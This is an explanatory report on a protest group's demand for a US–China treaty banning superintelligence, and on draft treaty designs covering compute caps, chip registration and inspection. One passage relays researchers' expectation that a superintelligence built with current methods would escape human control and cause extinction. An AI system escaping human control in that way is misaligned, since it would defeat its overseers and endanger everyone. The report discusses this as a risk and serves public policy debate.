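# Stop The AI Race's demand for a US–China AI treaty at the November 2026 Trump–Xi meeting

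## Who Stop The AI Race are, and the terms needed

Stop The AI Race is a protest group that campaigns against the competition between companies to build ever more powerful artificial intelligence. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, founded it, and it holds most of its marches in San Francisco, where several leading AI companies have offices. On 14 November 2026, about 150 people joined its protest outside the headquarters of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The Greek news site Skai.gr reported in *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026) that they asked Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities. The two presidents met on 19 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). They had already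 met that year in Beijing in May and in Washington in September.

The treaty was a new demand for the group, which for most of the year had asked for something quite different, and had asked company executives rather than heads of state. A few weeks before the protest, the word "superintelligence" also acquired a second, official meaning in Washington, so readers of statements about the Shenzhen meeting need to distinguish the two.

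### The hunger strike at Google DeepMind

The campaign goes back to September 2025. On 1 September, the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside the San Francisco office of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, taking only electrolytes and vitamins. Days later, Trazzi started a hunger strike in London outside Google DeepMind, the AI research lab of Google's parent company, as SF Standard (2025) reported. Remmelt (2025), in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*, reproduced the statement Trazzi posted at the start. "We are in an emergency", Trazzi said. He wrote that he had come to support Reichstadter, and he accused DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies of racing to create ever more powerful systems.

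Denys Sheremet travelled from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi's hunger strike on its third day, according to an interview in Dazed. Pulse's *AI Safety Activists Launch Hunger Strike at Google DeepMind* instead says that Sheremet began on 5 September and Trazzi then joined briefly, until he had to stop on medical advice. Trazzi's own post is dated 5 September, which supports Dazed's account of who came first. Only Pulse mentions the medical advice.

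The strikers' request to DeepMind was fairly modest. Stop The AI Race's event page for a later march describes the main request of the London protest as a conditional pause, in which DeepMind should be willing to stop if the other labs stopped too. According to the same page, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to this.

### The conditional pause

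In 2026 the group put the same request to the whole industry. According to the writer Robin Sloan's *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), it demanded that the chief executive of every major AI lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", on condition that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same". A frontier model is an AI model at or near the most capable level yet built. The demand would therefore pause work on stronger models but leave existing ones in use. Sloan, who marched with the group in July, stressed that he did not want a ban on language models, and repeated a common observation that businesses and researchers would need decades to absorb the ones they already have.

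The condition matters because if Anthropic, for example, stopped alone, OpenAI, Google and the Chinese labs would still build more powerful models, perhaps somewhat later. Anthropic would lose customers and most of its influence over how others build them. Each company can therefore keep going even if it sincerely prefers that everybody stop, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. In July, the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the labs and reported a growing consensus among their leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary, though none could risk slowing down alone.

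A conditional promise removes the disadvantage of going first. An executive who makes it doesn't have to do anything until all the rivals have made it too, and then they all stop together. "Once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause", Trazzi told a local television station in March, "I think we can enforce" it (Campbell 2026, *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*). Sloan joined the march largely because the protest movement had an objective that somebody could conceivably meet.

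The promise is easy to make but weak, because a single holdout anywhere in the world releases everyone else. A chief executive could sign it in good faith and never have to stop anything. The word "credibly" also sets a demanding condition, since companies would need some way to check on one another.

On its event page, Stop The AI Race listed some encouraging signs from AI companies besides Hassabis's remark. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said at Davos that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only two in the race, and OpenAI's charter contained a commitment to stop competing if another lab came closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work). But the group also complained that in February Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous. The Anthropic Institute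 came closest to agreeing to a pause, in a post that Sloan quotes at length. The institute wrote that if developers had a way to check that others had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

In a July post in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes* (2026), Trazzi argued that a company that "expects" to do something has not committed to it. He did not say whose statement he meant, but the Anthropic Institute's sentence uses the same verb.

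### From the labs to City Hall

The first San Francisco march, on 21 March 2026, went from Anthropic's office on Howard Street to OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Two days beforehand, Trazzi expected about 140 people, which he thought would make it the biggest AI safety protest in the United States so far. The speakers and allies he announced included Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that has long warned of extinction from AI, and David Krueger of the campaign group Evitable. Campbell put the crowd outside Anthropic at "dozens", which is lower than Trazzi's forecast but covers only the first stop.

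The second march was larger. The group first announced it for 27 June, starting again from Howard Street, but held it on 11 July in the other direction, from OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Hunter (2026), in *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco*, reported "hundreds", and Sloan, who walked with the marchers, put the number in the low hundreds. Not all of them came because of extinction risk. Trazzi relayed a remark by the blogger Scott Alexander that about half the participants came from the AI safety movement and the other half from groups like those that oppose data centres.

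Trazzi's demands changed between his posts before the two marches. In March he asked each chief executive to state whether the company would stop work on new frontier models if all the other major labs credibly stopped too. By July he wanted a commitment instead of a statement, for the reason he gave about the word "expects", and he made it conditional on every other major AI company "(and China)" stopping. The March wording already covered every major lab in the world, so "(and China)" strictly added nothing, but it drew attention to a difficulty with the whole approach. An American executive can promise to match a Chinese pause but cannot bring one about.

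In September Trazzi turned to government, starting with San Francisco's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had both just called for government intervention to pace frontier development, and Trazzi complained that the US government had not yet responded. So he announced a march on 17 September from OpenAI to Anthropic and then City Hall, to ask the mayor and the Board of Supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, reported about two dozen protesters that morning outside Dreamforce, a technology conference.

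The September demand fit poorly with the earlier ones. A pause enforced by a single city would have left labs in London, Beijing or the next county free to continue, which the conditional pause was meant to avoid. A treaty between the United States and China restores the condition but applies it to states instead of companies.

### PauseAI and Stop AI

Two other groups have similar names and attend the same protests, so one group's demands or conduct can easily be mistaken for another's. PauseAI is the oldest. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and it has grown into an international network with local chapters, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI US is a separate organisation led by Holly Elmore, who is based in Berkeley. It uses lawful means, such as demonstrating on Capitol Hill and meeting members of Congress.

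PauseAI asks governments for a treaty. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* quotes its position: "We are primarily asking for an international pause, enforced by a treaty", one that China would also have to sign. In November, Stop The AI Race moved much closer to PauseAI's request than it had been in March, but the two requests still differ. A pause on frontier development would stop work on the next generation of models however capable they are, while a ban on superintelligence might allow stronger models that fall short of it.

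Stop AI came out of a disagreement over tactics. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike outside Anthropic, both took part in PauseAI before launching the new group in 2024. They favoured illegal civil disobedience, and Elmore told Goldman that she "kicked them out". Stop AI later protested against OpenAI, and a member of its legal defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre. The group says it has always been nonviolent and removed both founders in 2025.

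These people all have ties to one another. Trazzi began his London hunger strike in support of Reichstadter. Stop AI took part in the march in March, and so, by Trazzi's account, did people from PauseAI. Photographs by Hunter show protesters holding up a giant "PAUSE AI" banner below OpenAI's offices in July. But Stop The AI Race has its own founder, and the conditional pause was its own demand. The distinction became important in April 2026, when a man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's house and reporters began asking which group he belonged to. PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said he had never been a member, although he had posted in both groups' online forums.

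### "Superintelligence" and "SI"

Among people who work on AI, superintelligence has long meant something beyond today's systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term for an intellect that greatly surpasses human abilities in almost every area (Stanciuc, 2026, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term ‘artificial intelligence’*). The protesters define it similarly, as AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities, but their bar is slightly lower because they omit "greatly". Neither definition includes a way to measure it.

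The Trump administration uses "super intelligence", or SI, as a new name for artificial intelligence in general. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directs federal agencies to use the term in their public statements, websites and reports. The White House's page *Lead the World in SI*, for example, promotes investment in "tech and SI" and a Super Intelligence Challenge for schoolchildren. The term there covers chatbots, data centres and everything else previously called AI, not just machines smarter than humans.

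On 22 September, Trump told the United Nations General Assembly, "We will only encourage super intelligence". In the administration's sense of the term, he was promising to support the AI industry, but a protester outside OpenAI would hear a promise to speed up development of the technology the treaty is supposed to ban. Walker (2026), in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*, noted that it was unclear whether Trump meant to invoke the older concept.

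Spelling doesn't reliably show which sense a writer intends. In *AI by any other name?*, an analysis for privacy professionals, Dickey writes the official term as one word and notes that the order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for the time being. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term. The deadline was therefore 28 November, nine days after the Shenzhen meeting. A statement that the two presidents had discussed "super intelligence" would thus not show whether they had discussed superintelligence in the protesters' sense.

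### Treaty, readout and verification

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty by these features, whatever its title, so a "protocol" or "memorandum" can be a treaty if the parties intend it to create legal obligations. Two leaders can also sign a joint statement that creates no legal obligations. The convention's definition excludes verbal understandings and one leader's description of a conversation to reporters.

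The public often learns about a summit from readouts, which are summaries of the meeting published by each government. Each government decides what to leave out of its own readout and doesn't need the other's approval. When a subject appears in only one readout, the other government may dispute the account or may have preferred to talk about something else, and the omission alone isn't enough to tell which.

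Verification is how each party to an agreement checks that the other is keeping it. In nuclear arms control, satellites photograph missile silos and inspectors visit bases to count weapons. According to the Anthropic Institute's post, which Sloan quotes, a check on AI developers would have to establish that the other developers have "actually stopped or slowed" and that nobody is using the slowdown to "jump ahead in secret".

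## What the protesters asked Trump and Xi to agree

Protesters gathered outside OpenAI on a Saturday, five days before Trump and Xi were due to meet. Much of what is known about the protest comes from Skai.gr, which drew on the French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP). An AFP correspondent reported the chants. The speeches and slogans below are translated from Greek, so the original English probably differed a little.

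Trazzi told the crowd he was afraid that American and Chinese companies would soon develop an AI intelligent enough to kill him and everyone else there. The protesters chanted that they didn't want a "robot war", and in another chant they called for someone to hit the brakes and slow down. Some carried placards with the message that nobody wins a race towards a cliff, and others called AI a weapon of mass destruction.

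The protesters asked Trump and Xi to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. This demand is stricter than their slogans, since companies that slowed down would still reach superintelligence eventually.

Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, explained why the protesters wanted both presidents involved. He argued that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains a lead, and if only the United States slows down, China gains one. Congress could deal with the first problem with a law binding both companies, but it can't bind Chinese developers, so the second problem requires Beijing's agreement.

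### The marches in other cities

Activists planned marches in several other cities for the same day. The plans for Paris are the most detailed. According to *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, a notice on the French activist listings site L'Agenda Militant Indépendant, the organisers would gather near the American embassy at 11 a.m. and walk along the Seine to a second rally near the Chinese embassy. They would finish at the Trocadéro, which they chose because the United Nations adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights there.

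The organisers of the Paris march wrote that they were holding it with Stop The AI Race and Pause IA, PauseAI's French counterpart. Eight days beforehand, *Une marche pour arrêter la course l'IA va traverser Paris* (Boero, 2026) reported that Pause IA had called the march to demand an international treaty. Stop The AI Race and the PauseAI network were therefore campaigning together for a treaty by November, at least in France.

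The Paris organisers also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington. Activists also planned marches in Toronto and Montreal, which the Paris organisers didn't mention. These announcements don't show how many people came. The figure of 150 is for San Francisco alone.

### A signed treaty or a decision to negotiate

The protesters may have wanted Trump and Xi to conclude a treaty at the Shenzhen meeting, or to agree there to start negotiating one. A joint announcement that talks on a ban would open in January, for example, would meet the second demand but not the first.

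Leaders can announce treaty negotiations well before they have a treaty to sign. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev announced in London in April 2009 that their governments would negotiate New START, the last big nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and they signed it in Prague a year later.

Two sources give some support to the stricter reading. Skai.gr reported that the protesters were seeking the "conclusion" of a treaty between Washington and Beijing, using the normal Greek term for finalising one. The Paris organisers wanted Trump and Xi to "conclure un accord" (conclude an agreement) to stop the AI arms race. The French wording is stronger evidence because the organisers wrote it themselves, while the Greek sentence is a journalist's paraphrase. The organisers also introduced their march by mentioning Trump's trip to China, so a reader could easily take the trip as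 the occasion for concluding the agreement.

But neither text sets a date for concluding the treaty. Both mention the meeting to explain why people were protesting that week, and Skai.gr reports that the protesters wanted the two leaders to "negotiate" a treaty. The most natural reading is that the protesters' goal was a concluded treaty and that they were asking the presidents to negotiate it. No source shows them demanding a signature in Shenzhen. The fairer test of the meeting is therefore whether Trump and Xi agreed to negotiate a ban, though a signed treaty would also have met the demand.

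### The longer list of demands

Derek Allen posted an event notice, with a Stop AI contact address, for a march from the same starting point on the same day, 14 November. Its list of demands was different and much longer, and included no more data centres, no military AI and no AI in schools.

It is unclear whether this was a separate event, but one event with two advertisements seems more likely. Stop AI had already joined Trazzi's march in March, and many of the people who marched in July came from groups like those that oppose data centres. Skai.gr also describes a single protest and names Trazzi as its organiser. However, Stop AI has its own history of protesting at OpenAI. According to the encyclopedia article *Stop AI*, police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of the company's offices. The two groups could therefore have met at the same address with separate programmes.

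It is also unclear who wrote the list. The contact address points to Stop AI, but the list doesn't look much like that group's core demand. In an older statement, Stop AI called on governments to "permanently ban the development of AGI" and to shut down every project working towards it, including OpenAI. That demand didn't mention schools or data centres. Allen may have written the list himself, or collected the wishes of several groups. There is no evidence that Trazzi wrote or endorsed it.

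Stop AI's older demand, a ban on AGI, is also stricter than the one reported on 14 November. AGI only has to match people, so a ban on it would take effect earlier than a ban on AI that exceeds them. Stop AI didn't emphasize this difference, and it cited a poll about "superintelligence" to show public support for its position. In that 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent it.

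Allen's list would in any case be a poor standard for judging the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi don't need each other's consent to keep AI out of schools or to stop building data centres. Military AI is the exception, since each country has an interest in what the other's armed forces do. But the two presidents could restrict military AI and still leave OpenAI free to develop superintelligence for civilian customers.

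### From chief executives to heads of state

In June, Stop The AI Race was still addressing its demand to company bosses. It planned to ask Hassabis, Amodei and Altman whether they would pause "if every other major AI company in the world pauses". But in the same announcement, it complained that OpenAI had been weakening its safety commitments while restructuring into a for-profit corporation. It also complained that Anthropic had abandoned a promise to pause. The group therefore had good reason to doubt that voluntary commitments would last, and a treaty would be harder to drop quietly.

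Amodei had said he couldn't slow down while "geopolitical adversaries" were developing the same technology about as fast. In March, the group called this reckless and asked him to make coordination possible by publicly committing to stop if the others did. The November demand addressed his argument more directly. If Chinese competition prevents Anthropic from stopping, an agreement with China is needed, and Trump was about to meet Xi, who could make one.

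Trazzi had already spoken of a US–China agreement in March, while he was asking chief executives for a conditional pause. His remark that month about enforcing the pause once everyone had agreed suggests he thought the companies would promise first and governments would come in afterwards. By November he was asking the governments to act without waiting for those promises.

Asking for a treaty also has drawbacks. The conditional pause would have stopped every major lab in the world from working on its next frontier model, but a treaty between the US and China wouldn't bind labs elsewhere, such as Mistral in France. American and Chinese companies could also keep building stronger models as long as these stayed below the treaty's threshold for superintelligence. And in March the group wanted independent auditors to check that labs had paused, while the treaty demand, as reported, includes no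 method of verification.

A treaty would require the American and Chinese governments to stop any company in their own countries that was unwilling to stop voluntarily, so the protesters would not have to rely on each company's goodwill.

### The parts of the demand that can be checked

The reported demand has four parts that readers can compare with the outcome in Shenzhen.

| Part | What the protesters asked for | What would meet it |
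|---|---|---|
| Parties | The United States and China | A commitment from both governments |
| Form | A treaty | A binding written text, or a decision to negotiate one |
| What is banned | Developing AI that exceeds human cognitive abilities | A prohibition on building such AI |
| Timing | Negotiations, with no reported deadline for signing | An agreement at the meeting to begin talks on a ban |

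An agreement between the United States and China alone would satisfy the French demand for an "international" treaty, because a treaty between two states is international and the protesters addressed only Trump and Xi. Other countries could join later but would not have to.

The ban is the part of the demand that vague wording could most easily obscure. Companies could obey a rule against letting AI launch weapons and still develop superintelligence. A promise to make AI safe would also allow development to continue. The US government officially uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so a statement about it would meet the demand only if the text made clear that the presidents meant AI beyond human abilities and intended to prohibit its development.

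The protesters asked for negotiations on a ban, and both governments would have to accept that as the subject. A decision to hold more talks about AI in general wouldn't be enough, though such talks might lead to a treaty one day.

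## What a treaty banning superintelligence would have to contain

The protesters' reported demand is one sentence long. A treaty that Washington and Beijing could sign and verify would also have to specify which computers the ban covers, who may inspect them and what happens to a country that cheats. The proposals below all come from other people, and there is no evidence that the protesters have adopted any particular draft.

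*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the main example. It has fifteen articles, written for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its ban would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think might take decades. A rival proposal from July 2026 would let AI keep advancing, but slowly and under mutual inspection.

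### Why both countries race

Suppose the United States and China each choose between halting work on superintelligence and racing to build it. The table gives each country's score for each outcome, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the American score first. The scores are illustrative.

| | China halts | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US halts** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries prefer a joint halt, which scores 3 for each, to a joint race, which scores 2. But the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It scores 4 instead of 3 if China halts, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. The same is true for China, so both race. This is the same prisoner's dilemma the companies face.

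Now suppose the two countries agree to halt and inspect each other. Inspectors catch cheating with probability p. If they do, the other country starts racing too, both get 2, and the cheater also suffers a penalty F, such as sanctions. Cheating then yields an average of 4(1 − p) + (2 − F)p, or 4 − (2 + F)p. Complying yields 3, so cheating is worse than complying once p is greater than 1/(2 + F). Inspectors therefore have to catch more than half of all cheating if there is no penalty, but only more than a quarter if the penalty is 2.

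Even with inspections, a deal requires each country to expect the other to comply. A country that is certain the other will cheat gets a payoff of 2 by refusing to sign and racing, but only 1 + p by signing and halting, which is less than 2 unless inspectors catch every cheat.

The argument fails if one side doesn't prefer the joint halt. Suppose American leaders believe they would win an open race, that the resulting superintelligence would obey them, and that winning is worth more than a halt. Their score for a joint race might then rise from 2 to 3.5. Even perfect inspection wouldn't persuade them to sign, because it would only address the fear that China might cheat. China would have to offer them something else, or they would have to change their minds about the danger.

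Scher and colleagues think such leaders would be wrong. They expect a superintelligence built with current methods to escape human control and probably cause human extinction, so a country that raced alone would not really get the 4. If both governments were sure of this, neither would want to race even if the other stopped. A treaty is therefore most useful when both are worried enough to prefer a joint halt but still tempted to race. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025.

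### A definition that works in advance

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond humans that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors can't apply this test to a system that doesn't exist yet, because developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Waiting until a finished model meets the definition would be too late.

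Scher and colleagues avoid this problem by presuming that any AI development that breaks the draft's other limits without permission is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. Inspectors then only have to check whether somebody exceeded a limit, rather than judge how intelligent the system would have been.

The drawback is a much broader ban than the one the protesters asked for. The draft would stop new models well short of superintelligence, partly because its authors want to halt progress before AI can automate AI research. But if a treaty relied only on the protesters' definition, any lab could claim that its next model would not be superintelligent, and nobody could prove otherwise in advance.

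In 1995, states agreed to a protocol prohibiting lasers designed to blind people permanently, before anyone had used them widely. That protocol was easier to write than a treaty banning superintelligence would be, because the negotiators knew what such a laser would look like.

### Limits on training compute

The draft's main limit is on training compute, the total arithmetic used to create a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no permission.

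Existing models could stay in use. Many of them exceed the main limit, and anyone can download some of them, so the draft instead caps their further training at 10²³ FLOP.

The main limit is low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times what the draft would permit, and it was already somewhat behind the best models when Scher and colleagues wrote. They chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Their precedent for a cap below existing levels is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

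The idea of a compute cap predates this draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) draws on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties to design a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

### Registering the chips

Governments can't enforce a compute limit unless they know where the chips are. Under the draft, any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which are widely used for AI, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to submit a register of its clusters, with their locations and serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

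The largest cluster that could legally go unregistered therefore has 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues assume it runs at half its peak speed, using low-precision arithmetic that makes training faster. It would then perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. To reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴ operations, it would have to run without a break for about 63 million seconds, or two years.

Sixteen H100s would take only 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which developers would need approval. The paper accepts that people could break this lower limit with unregistered chips, and it considers models of that size harmless for now. The limit on retraining existing models seems to leave a more serious gap. Somebody could download a powerful model and exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit after retraining it for 73 days on the same number of chips.

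Larger clusters would have to be hidden illegally, but they would be much faster:

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (prohibited above this) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days |

The proposal would therefore start with the largest clusters. Governments would be monitoring every cluster of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The proposal allows two years to find the rest, which is hard to reconcile with the 120-day deadline in its own treaty text.

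New chips are easier to track than old ones because so few companies make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) guessed that about three factories make the processors for all AI chips. But China is building its own supply chain, and inspectors would need access to that too.

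### Inspection

Inspectors would check that declared chips are used only for permitted work and search for undeclared chips.

For declared chips, the draft provides for resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use. Chips must exchange far more data to train a large model than to run a finished one. Slow connections between groups of chips would therefore make large training runs very inefficient but still let a company serve its customers. Inspectors could also rerun a small sample of the declared work and compare the results. Scher described both methods in his talk but warned that the research was at an early stage and that developers might learn to train over slow connections.

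Some checks need no new technology. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if the host country let them in, as Scher and Thiergart point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Using chips that report their own location would reduce the number of visits needed, but the owner might tamper with them.

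The two governments would also distrust each other's monitoring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data entering and leaving a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The records provide raw evidence of how a declared cluster was used. The paper does not cover finding undeclared chips.

That second job is harder, because a country can show inspectors a data centre but can't easily show them that it has no others. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the main challenges of verification, along with the conflict between transparency and security. Many methods have been suggested. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred measures. Many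 of the same measures recur across the proposals.

For suspicious sites, the draft borrows the "challenge inspection" from the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and each country can receive up to 20 of these visits a year. But every visit needs the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. A US–China treaty would probably need a rule like the Convention's, since each country's main worry would be a secret project in the other.

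### Limits on research

The draft also restricts research, because better methods produce stronger models from the same compute. The restrictions cover new training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading a training run over many small sites, and the design of faster AI chips. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery could continue.

American and Chinese officials would check this by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably a few hundred are critical to frontier development.

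This is the least convincing part of the draft. Scher called it "one of our big question marks" and described the list of methods as a kitchen-sink approach. He also said it would work only while humans do most of the research. If AI systems take over that research, inspectors would have to find out what people are using existing models for, which is much harder than tracking a few thousand employees. He gave that warning in August 2025, and models have become far more capable since.

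A research ban might also be unconstitutional in the United States. American law treats some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that even its own study of verification could guide people who want to evade the rules.

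### Penalties

Under the draft, a country suspected of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away AI hardware or call for sanctions. But the council acts by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

The draft therefore also lets countries act on their own. If there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence, any member may sabotage the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as an act of war. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as a precedent.

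Unlike Iran, China and the United States both have nuclear weapons to retaliate with. An American president might well decide that bombing a Chinese data centre was more dangerous than tolerating it, and Chinese leaders would know this. F may therefore be much smaller in practice than on paper, and inspectors would have to catch a larger share of violations to deter both sides from cheating.

### Other countries

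A lasting ban would have to include countries besides the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The draft gives other countries a strong incentive to join. Members could buy AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would normally get none. Taiwan is a special case, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but China doesn't recognise it as a state. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's position under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It isn't a member, but considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits inspectors.

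### Leaving the treaty

The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" (a standard phrase in arms control) threatened its supreme interests. During those 12 months, it would have to surrender or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its chipmaking equipment.

It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing this. A government that leaves the treaty to build superintelligence needs its chips, and the others could take them only by force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as having each country install switches in the other's data centres that can permanently shut down the chips.

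### The slowdown proposed in July 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. *Plan A* recommends that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look*.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some of the plan's writing, describes a deal in which the US and China would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both could audit. Companies would keep training stronger models below a ceiling that both governments raised at the same pace. In the mid-2030s they would pause at the level of the best human experts and use systems of that level to work out how to make a superintelligence safe.

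Plan A and the draft agreement both rely on tracking chips, but the draft prohibits sharing dangerous methods, while Plan A would make companies publish nearly everything about how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios that this publication would let outsiders "check the AI company's homework".

Plan A also deliberately avoids a long halt. Astral Codex Ten argues that agreements between rivals tend to collapse, citing New START, which expired in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal. After a collapse, the race could resume even faster than before because there would be more and better chips. Kokotajlo would therefore have each side's new data centres destroyed if the deal broke down.

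The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements. In one scene, the American president and Xi simply bargain and threaten each other over a new training method. One of the plan's authors replied that even this would be better than the current situation, and that they would welcome a better procedure. The draft agreement has a clearer rule, which keeps the existing limits in force if the council can't agree on a proposed change.

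It is doubtful whether Plan A would satisfy the protesters, because it calls for companies to keep advancing towards superintelligence, even though it would prohibit superintelligence itself for over a decade. It also might not take the form of a treaty. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said he didn't imagine the two countries signing "a big treaty" and going home. He compared the plan to the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials were in constant contact.

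Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post published before Xi's September visit to Washington, makes a much simpler proposal, which would only limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may build. Large data centres show up in satellite images, so the limit would be fairly easy to check. But companies could keep developing stronger models with the data centres they already have.

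### Objections to a ban

A government might sign the treaty but keep some chips back to train AI in secret. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. Sales records wouldn't reliably show where these chips are. Beijing could still find and declare them, but American inspectors would struggle to tell whether it had declared them all.

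Supporters of a treaty reply that a large project is hard to hide. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average American home, so a cluster of 10,000 uses as much as a town. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project thinks that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

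That estimate is less reassuring for a ban than for a slowdown. Under Plan A, the monitored companies keep advancing, so a secret project with few chips falls further behind. Under a ban, everyone else stops advancing, so a secret project can work slowly without falling further behind. Scher and colleagues therefore argue that the absolute number of hidden chips matters, not only their share of the total.

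Better algorithms would soon make a fixed compute limit useless. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by about a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 unregistered H100s could do in three days.

This is why the draft restricts research as well as compute and lets officials lower the limits quickly. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A, one commenter suggested that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of compute. If so, a compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress. Another commenter thought researchers would probably discover a far more efficient method anyway, and wanted criminal penalties for spreading such ideas. Kokotajlo replied that such penalties would make it harder for the public to judge the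 risks. If the second commenter is right, a treaty without an effective research ban would only delay superintelligence, and that ban is the part inspectors are least able to check.

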